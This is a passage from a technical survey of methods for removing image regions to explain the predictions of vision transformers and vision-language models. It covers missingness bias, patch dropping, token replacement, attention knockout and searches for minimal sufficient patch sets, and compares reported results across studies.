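Jain and colleagues called errors caused by the replacement content, rather than by the loss of the original content, "missingness bias". They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and compared two classifiers, ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image, and ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding patch vectors for ViT-S.

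ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Over the whole dataset, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong predictions had little to do with what was still visible. ViT-S kept its original prediction much more often, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

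*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known figures on this difference. With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of almost the same size, still reached 70%. DeiT-B, a larger version, reached 37% with 90% of the image removed.

Naseer and colleagues called their procedure PatchDrop, but they set the pixels to zero and left the black patches in the input. Their result shows that DeiT-S tolerates black squares, but not whether deleting patch vectors works better. Jain and colleagues compared the two methods. Their Vision Transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even with black pixels, and even less when they deleted the vectors.

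Self-attention may be only part of the explanation. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, studied how gradually a classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed. They found that the type of normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers, made more difference than the choice between attention and convolution. Some models that contain a transformer may therefore still be sensitive to the fill.

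The bias can make an attribution map meaningless. LIME, a common attribution method, hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random ones. Removing the top-ranked regions also flipped ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate whether the ranking came from ResNet-50, another model or chance. For the Vision Transformer with deleted patches, removing the regions that its own ranking placed highest flipped its predictions fastest.

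In another test, closer to the photograph of the dogs and the cat, Jain and colleagues trained models to list every type of object in a scene. They then removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the lists of other objects changed. The Vision Transformer's lists changed less than ResNet-50's. If covering a dog changes the score for "cat", the fill may be the cause, but the model may also have learned that some objects tend to appear together.

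Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removal:

Missingness bias = KL(class frequencies with patches removed ‖ class frequencies on full images)

Suppose a brain-scan classifier predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on complete scans, but predicts "healthy" 90% of the time when half of each scan is blacked out. The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Part of that shift could be legitimate, because a scan with its tumour covered looks healthy. Sridhar and colleagues found a skew towards "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

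One way to reduce the bias caused by removing patches is to correct the model's output without changing the model. If z is the list of raw scores for the classes, the corrected scores are Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fitted to make the prediction for an image with missing patches match the prediction for the complete image. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture. The tests did not include VLMs. For m possible answers, the correction has m² + m parameters, which is 6 for a yes/no question but more than 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Because the correction is fitted to recover the original answer, it may also hide some of the drop in score that attribution is meant to measure.

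Another option is to repeat the experiment with several fills. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, does this and reports the average effect, but an average can hide differences between fills. If black fill lowers the score for "dog" by 0.6 and inpainting doesn't lower it at all, the mean of 0.3 describes neither result. Reporting the fills separately would reveal this difference, which probably means that either the black shape caused the drop or the inpainted picture still contained enough evidence of a dog.

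### Before, inside or after the encoder

The encoder mixes information between patches, so the point at which the experimenter intervenes determines which copies of it disappear.

Mixing happens in every self-attention layer. In a single attention head, the update to patch i is:

Update to patch i = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from patch j, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. If a lawn patch beside dog A has a tenth of its attention weight on the dog's patches, a tenth of its update comes from the dog. Neo and colleagues' experiment with neighbouring tokens suggests that deleting the dog's tokens after the encoder doesn't remove that contribution.

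Information may also spread beyond neighbouring patches. Some tokens have vectors of unusually large norm, or length, and researchers hypothesise that these "register" tokens hold information about the whole image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues identified them by a norm more than two standard deviations above the mean, but replacing them hardly changed their models' accuracy. If a register token on the lawn stores information about the dogs, a mask drawn around the dogs will leave that information in place.

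Changing the pixels prevents copies of the dog's information from surviving in other tokens, because the encoder never receives the dog. But the encoder spreads the replacement content in the same way, so a black rectangle can affect the tokens for the lawn and the other dog.

#### Dropping patches and masking attention in the encoder

Dropping a patch from the encoder's input avoids both problems. After the model split the image into patches and added position vectors, Jain and colleagues deleted the vectors of the chosen patches and ran the remaining layers on the rest. The other patches kept their original positions because the position vectors were added before the deletion. When a region covered only part of a patch, they dropped the whole patch, so they removed slightly more than the region.

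In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) got the same effect by masking attention. Before the network converts attention scores into weights, they set the scores for the removed patches to a large negative number, which makes their weights practically zero. If a patch's attention weights for three others are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Every layer needs the mask, because information from the removed patches would reach other patches through any layer without it.

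Masking a patch inside the encoder is enough for a classifier or a CLIP encoder that reads only the class token. In a generative VLM, the masked patch still has its own vector, which passes through the encoder and reaches the language model unless the experimenter discards it there too. In models that merge blocks of patches, such as Qwen3-VL, dropping a single patch leaves an incomplete block, so it is simpler to remove whole blocks.

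A model that has only seen complete images may still respond oddly to partial ones. Covert and colleagues found that training with random masks was important, and suggested fine-tuning a copy of the model to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from random subsets of patches. The ideal copy would output:

g(visible patches) = average of f(full image) over all images containing those patches

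If a lead and a water bowl remain visible, the retrained copy should still give "dog" a high probability, because most images that match the visible part probably contain a dog. The copy is then estimating what the hidden part contained. Jain and colleagues object to retraining more generally because a conclusion about the new model may not hold for the original.

Jain and colleagues also found retraining unnecessary for Vision Transformers with dropped patches. This seems to contradict Covert and colleagues, but Jain and colleagues counted how often the top answer changed, while Covert and colleagues compared entire probability distributions. Probabilities can become unreliable even when the top answer stays the same, and Shapley values depend on the probabilities.

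#### Replacing visual tokens

In a generative VLM, it is often easiest to replace the visual tokens just before they enter the language model. A token set to zero keeps its place in the sequence and can still receive attention. In a simple attention layer without bias terms, a zero vector gets an attention score of 0, and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose three tokens have exponentials of 5, 3 and 2, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zeroing the first token changes its exponential to 1, so the weights become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The zeroed token receives a sixth of the attention but adds nothing to the layer's output. Blocking attention to it would have given weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

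Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead used the average of the visual tokens from the ImageNet validation images. This average keeps the typical statistics of a visual token and removes what is specific to the image being explained. But it may not resemble any real token, and a long run of identical vectors is itself unusual.

*OmniTrace* (2026) measured how much damage such a run can do in models that take text, images, audio and video. Replacing a random passage of text with copies of the average vector lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 nats per token, so the probability of each token fell to about 18% of its previous value. The drop was the same whichever passage was replaced. With blank tokens, the drop was only 0.03 nats, which left the probability at 97% of its previous value. For video and audio, the average vector and an empty input gave similar results. A fill can therefore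 be harmless for one kind of input and very damaging for another, and hiding random regions of the same size as the dog is a simple way to find out which applies.

#### Blocking attention in the language model

Blocking attention inside the language model leaves the visual tokens as they are but stops other positions from reading them. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, set the attention scores for a region's tokens to minus infinity in all layers and heads. They then measure the fall in the log-probability of each token the model had written:

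Effect of region R on a token = log p(token) − log p(token with R blocked)

Removing a patch at its token positions in the language model adds no foreign content to the image. In Qwen3-VL, this also removes the patch's visual features that enter at the language model's first three layers, because they arrive at the same positions as the visual tokens. However, it cannot remove information that the encoder has already copied into other patches' tokens. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, for example, the lawn's tokens may still contain information about the dog.

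Blocking attention to a region in only some layers shows which layers use information from it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues prevented all tokens after the image from attending to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. This hurt LLaVA-1.5's performance most in its early and middle layers, and InternVL-3.5's most in its middle and later ones. Blocking LLaVA-1.5's late layers made little difference, presumably because the necessary information about the object had already reached the text positions. An experimenter who tested only those layers could wrongly conclude that the object was irrelevant.

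Replacing a token partway through the language model is harder to interpret. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) argue in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that visual tokens gradually lose their connection to their own patches inside the language model, and that some of their information moves into the text tokens. By a late layer, a visual token's position in the grid may not reliably indicate what it contains.

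### Inserting one patch into a blank image

The reverse experiment starts with an empty image and adds the internal activations of one patch. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) calls its version CAAP and gives two reasons for it: removing one patch at a time underestimates evidence that several patches share, as with the two dogs, and showing one patch on a blank background removes the context that helped the network interpret it.

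CAAP runs the encoder on the original photograph and on a blank image and stores the activations from both. For each patch, it replaces the blank image's activations at the patch's position and the eight positions around it with those from the photograph. It does this from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24 in the CLIP encoder). The class token then attends to this combination, and the resulting score for the target class is the patch's attribution. CAAP gives each patch its own class token, so it can compute the whole map in one pass after the stored runs.

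The cut-off follows from how the CLIP encoder mixes information. Attention between patches of the same object increased up to the middle layers, while in later layers they exchanged more information with the background. Stopping too early therefore transfers little more than edges and textures, and stopping too late brings in information from all over the photograph.

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on four Vision Transformers. For CLIP, CAAP's deletion area was 34.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 44.3 for the next-best method, and its insertion area was 75.9, about the same as RISE's 75.8. CAAP's highest point fell on the annotated object in 74% of images, compared with 56% for Grad-CAM. But on DeiT3, a gradient-based method had a better insertion area than CAAP, 69.5 against 64.8. The deletion and insertion tests also use constant fill and blur, so they are open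 to the same doubts as any other experiment that replaces pixels.

Whether the blank image was black, white, average-coloured, noise or blurred noise had little effect on the deletion and insertion scores. Transferring a single patch without its neighbours worked worst. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of real and blank activations still did not occur in the network's training, and they leave generative models to future work.

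If a photograph contains two interchangeable dogs, CAAP should give both a high score, because either dog's activations can support the prediction alone. But those activations are computed from the full photograph, so dog A's may include information from dog B. A high score for A therefore doesn't prove that A's pixels would be enough without B. Running the encoder with only dog A visible tests this directly, and the difference between the two scores gives some idea of how much the context contributed.

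### Choosing a method

For asking which of several dogs a prediction depends on, inpainting each dog before encoding is the most direct choice, with dropped patches as a check that doesn't rely on a second network's painting. The other methods are better suited to narrower questions:

| Removal method | Question it answers | What it leaves behind or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or grey fill | Does the score change when a flat shape covers the region? | An outline, sharp edges and a colour the model may interpret |
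| Blur | Does the model need the region's fine detail? | Colours and rough shapes |
| Noise | Does the score change when random texture covers the region? | A texture that ordinary photographs lack |
| Inpainted background | What would the model answer if the object had not been there? | Shadows, related objects or invented details |
| Dropping the patch from the encoder's input, or masking attention to it in every encoder layer | What does the model answer from the other patches alone? | A partial image that the model may not have learned to handle; with masking, the patch's own token |
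| Replacing the visual token by zero | Does the language model need the vector at this position? | Copies in other tokens, and an empty token that attracts attention |
| Replacing the visual token by an average vector | Does the language model need what is specific to this token? | Copies in other tokens, and possibly an unnatural run of identical vectors |
| Blocking attention in the language model | Does the language model read this position, and in which layers? | Copies in other tokens |
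| Inserting the patch's activations into a blank image | Is the information stored at this position enough for the prediction? | Information that the patch took in from the rest of the photograph |

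## Experiments that remove one region at a time

The simplest ablation is to remove one object and count how often the answer changes. Neo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 and the three question formats described in the first section. They selected 4,318 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with outlined and labelled objects. Each photograph had fewer than four labelled objects, and the target object covered only about 13 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. They replaced the chosen tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet images.

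The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned the object before the replacement but not after it. LLaVA-Phi is a related model that uses a different language model.

| Tokens replaced (average number in LLaVA-1.5) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens (12.6) | 33% | 47% |
| The same plus one ring of neighbours (33.4) | 72% | 83% |
| The same plus two rings (60) | 77% | 90% |
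| Tokens with the highest gradient scores (40) | 49% | 61% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 9% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5% | 8% |

The LLaVA-1.5 percentages probably come from far fewer than 4,318 photographs. Every figure for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens (for example, 33.33% is 13/39 and 71.79% is 28/39). With 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 49% for the object's own tokens and 56% to 83% when the ring is included. The ring clearly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The LLaVA-Phi percentages show the same pattern and fit a sample of 1,140 descriptions, so they are stronger evidence.

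### What the ring of neighbours adds

If the encoder spread information about an object evenly over the grid, no small group of tokens would matter much. Some image classifiers come close to this. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied a Vision Transformer's classification layer to single patches after the last layer, and on average one patch was enough to classify about 76% of the validation images correctly. If instead each token described only its own patch, removing the ring around the object's tokens as well as the tokens themselves would have no further effect.

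LLaVA-1.5 falls between the two. Information about the object is concentrated at its location and seems to spread to the adjacent tokens, but not much further, since the second ring adds only five percentage points. Choosing tokens by location also worked better than choosing them by gradient. Neo and colleagues had to replace 100 high-gradient tokens to reach the same 77% that they got by replacing the 60 tokens of the object and its two rings.

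The ring's effect may have causes other than spillover. The ring also contains the object's immediate surroundings, such as the plate under a sandwich, and any part of the object that the original selection missed. Removing the ring alone would help separate these explanations, but Neo and colleagues removed it only together with the object. If removing it alone made little difference, the object's tokens and the ring would be partial substitutes, much like the two dogs.

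A token can also contain information that the answer doesn't depend on. For a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues used the language model's output layer to convert the activations at each visual token's position into words. Some background tokens gave numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the description, and the numbers still appeared afterwards, so the language model may have produced them itself.

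In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal experiment on video with four LLaVA models. They used only questions that the models answered correctly before any tokens were replaced. Replacing an average of 354 object tokens reduced accuracy on open questions from 100% to between 17% and 61%, depending on the model. Replacing 500 random tokens reduced it to between 85% and 94%.

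They then replaced the object's visual tokens with the language model's vector for its name, such as "towel". In the model whose accuracy had fallen to 17%, accuracy recovered to 83%. This shows that the language model can use a word at a position that normally holds visual information. But the questions were about which object was involved, so the replacement gave the model the answer. The recovery therefore provides little evidence about how visual tokens normally represent a towel.

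### Removing the middle of an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran similar experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5, with two tasks. For classification, the model listed all the objects in the photograph, choosing from a fixed set of categories. For localisation, it gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. They measured each box's overlap with the correct box as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score is the average success rate at minimum overlaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

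They replaced every token that touched the object by at least one pixel, in both of the views of the image that InternVL receives. They also repeated the experiment after shrinking or enlarging this group of tokens:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B, classification | LLaVA-1.5 7B, localisation | InternVL-3.5 8B, classification | InternVL-3.5 8B, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 35% | 83% | 73% |
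| Object without its outer two layers | 58% | 35% | 83% | 73% |
| Object without its outer layer | 55% | 32% | 82% | 72% |
| Whole object | 19% | 6% | 33% | 11% |
| Whole object plus one ring | 11% | 1% | 24% | 4% |
| Whole object plus two rings | 11% | 0.3% | 21% | 2% |

Replacing 16% of InternVL's tokens at random lowered its scores by only 0.3 percentage points in classification and 2 in localisation, so the damage doesn't come only from the number of tokens replaced.

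The ring had an effect here too, even though the original selection already included every token that touched the object, so missed edges can't be the whole explanation. The extra loss in classification was 8 to 10 percentage points, much less than the increase from 33% to 72% in Neo and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in object size and in the question asked, but some of the earlier increase may have come from parts of the object outside the original selection.

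More surprisingly, removing the middle of an object barely affected either task, whereas removing the whole object greatly reduced performance on both. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. The results also suggest that much of this information is duplicated there, so the outer tokens can replace the inner ones. An attribution map made by removing one patch at a time could therefore give the middle of a dog a value near zero even when the prediction depends entirely on the dog.

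Two things limit this conclusion. The dataset included objects as small as 0.4% of the image, or about two of LLaVA-1.5's tokens. Such objects have no interior to remove, so they pull the average towards the result with nothing removed. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also didn't test removing the outer layer while keeping the middle, so it is unclear whether the edge is especially informative, perhaps because it shows the outline, or whether any large enough part of the object would be as informative.

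The main result held on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where removing the object reduced InternVL's localisation from 86% to 26%. Classification fell from 97% to 53%, so InternVL still listed more than half of the removed objects. Pascal VOC has 20 categories, compared with 80 in COCO, so a missing object may be easier to guess.

#### Shuffling and copying tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also changed the order of the tokens without removing any. Shuffling all the visual tokens hardly affected classification. InternVL's score fell by 2 percentage points and LLaVA-1.5 7B's rose by 4. These models apparently need the content of the tokens, but not their arrangement, to list the objects in a photograph. Localisation did depend on the arrangement, and a full shuffle reduced it to below 5% in every model.

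Shuffling only the tokens within the object gave mixed results:

| Localisation score | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Object's tokens shuffled | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| All tokens shuffled | 2% | 0.3% | 5% |

Shuffling within the object had a slight effect on LLaVA-1.5, but it reduced InternVL's localisation score by almost half. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the effect as slight, which is not accurate for InternVL.

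In another test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues enlarged objects by copying randomly chosen object tokens into the surrounding area. In a face, for example, a token from an eye might end up below the mouth. The predicted boxes expanded to match the enlarged area in both model families. The researchers use "containerization" to mean that an object's tokens together mark its location, largely regardless of their order. The copying results support this for both families, but the shuffling results suggest that InternVL also uses the order within the object.

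### Questions about where objects are

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs both objects to answer a question about the relation between them. They used 614 photographs, each showing two objects, such as household items. The model chose one of four descriptions of where the target object was relative to the reference object. In a separate task, it drew a box around each object. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of one object with an average token, as in the earlier studies.

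For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the results were:

| Tokens replaced | Box around the target | Box around the reference | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target plus one ring | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference plus one ring | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

After the removal, Qwen2.5-VL could no longer draw an accurate box around the target, but it still gave the right relation almost 95% of the time. Only this model provides a clear test, because the LLaVA-1.5 models scored low on the relations even with nothing removed. The 13B version scored 40%. The 7B version scored 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give, which left little room for its accuracy to fall.

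Liu and colleagues conclude that a VLM needs the objects' approximate locations but not their exact boundaries. The results support the claim about boundaries, but they don't show that the model can do without information about the target's position, because replacing the target's tokens may not remove that information.

Suppose a mug stands to the left of a plate. Replacing the mug's tokens gives the language model a block of identical average tokens to the left of the plate's tokens. The block no longer looks like a mug, but it shows where something is missing. The plate's position may also help, because in a photograph of two objects, a plate on the right suggests that the other object is on the left.

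The results therefore fit a model that can work out the relation from either object. The leave-one-out drop would then be small for both, as it is for two dogs when either is enough. Removing the mug and the plate together would test this, but the published table covers only one object at a time. Painting the tabletop over the mug before encoding would also be a useful test, because it would leave no block of average tokens.

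Another experiment in the study suggests that the objects' positions do matter. Liu and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the object tokens in every layer of the language model. Unlike replacement with average tokens, this also prevents the text tokens from attending directly to the positions the objects occupied. The intervention reduced accuracy on relation questions more than any of their tests on a few layers at a time, and it brought LLaVA-1.5 13B close to chance.

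### Pictures that contradict the model's expectations

Removing part of an image can also make an answer more likely. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of unusual scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Asked to complete "The wolf is howling at the" without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17%, below "sun" at 26%.

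The study kept 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT, after excluding those in which the model already scored the unusual word above the expected one without the picture. With the picture, the expected word still scored higher in 27% of cases. To find which parts of the picture made the unusual word score higher in the other cases, Ortu and colleagues identified the 20 attention heads that most favoured that word. They ranked the visual tokens by how strongly these heads attended to them and set the highest-ranked tokens to zero.

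Removing the top 10% to 30% of tokens sharply increased the share of expected answers, which eventually levelled off at around 80%. Removing the same number of random tokens had little effect. Removing tokens ranked by gradients also restored expected answers, but less effectively.

The expected answer, "moon", fits the common saying that wolves howl at the moon, but it is wrong for this picture. The model returned to that answer after the tokens were removed, which shows that they carried the evidence for the sun. Without that evidence, the model gave the answer it would have given from the sentence alone.

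Up to 30% of an image is a large area, and the highest-ranked tokens don't have to form a single region. To check whether the heads attended to the unusual object, Ortu and colleagues outlined it in 20 pictures. In Gemma 3, another VLM, the selected heads gave a patch of the object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as a patch of background. The ratio was 1.7 for gradients and 0.9 for random heads. The ranking therefore favors the object, although the sample is small.

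### Selecting images in which the object is necessary

A model that answers from expectation can give the same answer after the object is removed. In Guo and colleagues' test with edited-out parts, the ten models recognised the part in at least 93% of the original images, but correctly reported it as not visible in only 44% to 75% of the 118 edited images. When told that an object detector had found nothing, most still scored below 75%. *BEAF* (2024), which compares answers before and after editing an object out, found that LLaVA-1.5 13B often still answered "yes" after the removal.

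The wording of the question affects how often models answer as if a removed object were still in the image. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted out an object and asked, "Is there a [object] in the image?", the models wrongly answered yes in 56% to 70% of cases. When the models had to list the objects, they included the missing one in 27% to 45% of cases, so the main experiments used lists.

Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. filtered their photographs to keep only cases in which the model fails once the object is hidden, which guards against such guesses. The studies of video and spatial relations used similar filters.

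The filter makes it easier to find where the information about an object is stored. If the model could guess "dog" from a lead on the grass, replacing the dog's tokens would change nothing, no matter where the information about the dog was stored. But because the filter selects photographs in which the object is necessary for the prediction, the resulting percentages don't measure how often models depend on the object in ordinary photographs.

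Suppose a model correctly names a dog in 100 photographs. When the dog is painted out, the model fails on 40 of them but still answers correctly on the other 60, using the lead and the lawn. Replacing the dog's tokens then changes the answer in 36 of the 40 and in 6 of the 60. A study that filters out the 60 photographs reports an effect of 90%, while the effect over all 100 is 42%. The first figure is better for locating where the information is stored, and the second for estimating how often the model needs it. Researchers could report both, because filtering already requires running the model on every photograph.

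The filter also makes duplicate evidence harder to find. If the model can answer correctly from either of two dogs, painting out one won't make it fail, so the filter rejects the photograph. The object studies had already excluded images with several objects of the target's kind.

The random-token results largely rule out another concern, that the filter selects photographs the model was already unsure about, so that almost any disturbance would change its answer.

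Schaumlöffel and colleagues' filter should have left only objects that all three models could identify, yet LLaVA-1.5 7B listed just 58% of them when nothing had been removed. The filter may have used a different question from the main experiment, in which case the models might still have guessed some objects from context when asked for a list. That could partly explain why InternVL still listed 21% of the objects after all their tokens and two surrounding rings were removed. Some information about the object may also have spread further than two tokens. The results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

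### Blocking attention instead of removing tokens

Attention knockout is the usual name for blocking attention inside the language model, as described in the previous section. It tests one route by which information about an object can reach the answer, while removing the object's tokens tests whether the model needs that information.

Neo and colleagues applied it to the 100 photographs with open questions. They blocked the last position in the text, where LLaVA-1.5 produces its answer, from reading the object's tokens and the ring around them. The effect depended on the layers:

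| Layers with blocked attention | Performance that remained |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% |
| 5–14 | 99% |
| 11–20 | 90% |
| 15–24 | 82% |
| 21–31 | 89% |
| All | 67% |

Information about the object therefore seems to reach the answer position mainly in the middle and later layers. But even with the direct route blocked in every layer, two-thirds of the performance remained. When Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens with the average token, only 13% of the initially correct answers stayed correct. Much of the information must have reached the answer by another route when the direct one was blocked.

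Information about the object can also reach the answer position indirectly, for example through the question tokens, which come after the image and can attend to the object's tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a similar indirect route for text. Blocking the answer position from attending to the question reduced accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because other tokens attended to the question and passed on its content. For this reason, *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) treats knockout as a measure of what the direct route adds at each layer, not of all the information that comes from the object.

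Schaumlöffel and colleagues' version of knockout stopped all the text after the image from attending to the object's tokens, so information could not pass from those tokens to the question and then to the answer.

#### Whether the model normally uses the blocked route

A more serious objection is that blocking a route can change how the model works. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* compared knockout with a test that swaps information instead of blocking it. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two photographs of different objects. They then took the activations of the question's words from one run and inserted them into the other. As a result, the words carried information about one object while the visual tokens carried information about the other.

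When the model had to name the object, its answer matched the visual tokens in 97% of 61 pairs, so it was evidently getting the object's identity directly from the image. Yet blocking this direct route in every layer raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The model could still get the same information from the words of the question. Someone using only knockout would have wrongly concluded that the direct route was unimportant.

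Knockout can also lead to the opposite mistake, overstating a route's importance. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, LLaVA-1.5 7B named the shape correctly every time. Blocking the question's words from reading the image reduced its accuracy to 24.5%, the same as with no image, while blocking the direct route reduced it by only half a percentage point. Yet the swapping test pointed to the direct route for this task in LLaVA-1.5 as well. A drop in accuracy after knockout shows that blocking a route can affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses that route.

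The model may also compensate only partly for a removed region. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the image to the question and found that later layers made up for some of the loss.

Removing a region can also change how the model uses the rest of the image. If a model doesn't use the lead on the lawn while the dog is visible but does once the dog is gone, the leave-one-out drop will understate how much the model relied on the dog in the original photograph. A swap can help here. The experimenter replaces the dog's tokens with those of a cat from a similar photograph, leaves the lead in place, and asks the model which animal is in the picture. If the answer changes to "cat", the animal's tokens outweigh the lead when the two point to different answers, even if the lead alone would have been enough for the model to answer "dog".

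## Searches for small sets of patches that are enough for the prediction

Removing one region at a time can miss evidence that appears in two regions. A search over combinations looks for small groups of patches that preserve the prediction when everything else is hidden. If an image contains two dogs and the search finds one such group on each, either dog is enough for the prediction.

Even a coarse grid has too many subsets of patches to test them all. A 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ subsets, about 563 trillion, and more than 8 billion of them contain exactly ten patches. Practical methods therefore test only the most promising subsets.

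### Beam search on a 7 by 7 grid

Shitole and colleagues searched for minimal sufficient sets in VGG, a convolutional image classifier that predates VLMs. Their beam search works on several sets at once and adds one patch to each at every step:

1. An existing attribution method ranks the 49 patches. The w highest-ranked patches become w starting sets of one patch each.
2. The search extends each set in 15 ways, using the 15 highest-ranked patches that the set doesn't yet contain.
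3. VGG scores all 15w candidates, with the hidden patches blacked out.
4. The search keeps the w highest-scoring candidates and returns to step 2, until the sets reach 90% of VGG's confidence on the full image.

With w = 3, each step takes at most 45 model runs, so growing the sets to ten patches takes at most 405.

A set that reaches the threshold isn't necessarily minimal. If the search starts with a patch of lawn and then adds enough of dog A, the lawn patch is unnecessary. To confirm that a set is minimal, the experimenter must check that removing any part of it lowers the score below 90%.

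The initial ranking also limits which sets the search can find. The tenth patch added to a set must be one of the 24 highest-ranked patches. If the attribution method ranks every patch of dog B below the top 24, no set of ten or fewer patches will include dog B, even if dog B is enough for the prediction.

Shitole and colleagues found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of ImageNet validation images. When they instead chose the patches with the attribution methods Grad-CAM or I-GOS, ten patches were enough for only about half of the images. Blurring the removed patches instead of blacking them out made small sets sufficient for more images, perhaps because black patches add edges that disturb the classifier.

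Many images had more than one sufficient set. With a beam width of w = 15, 18% had at least two sets that shared no patches, and 31% had between two and five if any two sets could share one patch. The paper also gives averages of about two and five sets per image, which don't fit these percentages. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same research group, supports the percentages. It reports that about 30% of images had more than one set when one shared patch was allowed. The true share may be higher, because widening the beam from w = 3 to w = 15 raised the share of images with non-overlapping sets from 13% to 18%, and a still wider beam might find more.

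### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues drew a structured attention graph to show which patches matter most within each sufficient set, since a list of the sets doesn't show this. The graph starts with up to three sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the smaller sets left by removing one patch at a time, with VGG's confidence for each. It continues until the confidence falls below 40%.

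In one seaside photograph, VGG mistook a fence for a shopping cart. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52%, and adding its reflection raised this to more than 83%. The reflection alone wasn't enough for the prediction.

The researchers tested the graphs on 100 engineering students. Each student saw ten photographs and predicted which of two partly covered versions VGG would score higher. In the main comparison, of 60 students, those with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers. Those with an I-GOS map averaged 5.4 and those with a Grad-CAM map 5.3, barely better than the 5 expected from guessing.

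The other 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Accuracy fell significantly when the graph didn't highlight its relevant parts, and when it showed only the sufficient sets without the smaller combinations below them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the full graphs took about 70% longer to use than ordinary maps. The task used images with several sufficient sets, where a single map leaves out the most, so the graph's advantage may be smaller for images with only one.

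### Disjunctive and compositional models

For an image of two dogs, a list of minimal sufficient sets can't show whether the score depends on both dogs being present together or each dog adds half of it. Scoring the subsets separates these cases, because one dog alone keeps half of the score only in the second.

Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to 5,000 ImageNet images. They found minimal sufficient sets by beam search, removed patches from each set one at a time, and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the classifier's original confidence. They call a model "compositional" if it combines many parts of the image to make its prediction, so losing some of them lowers its confidence only gradually. A "disjunctive" model can use any of several small sets, but its confidence drops quickly when a set is incomplete.

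| Model | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional design) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

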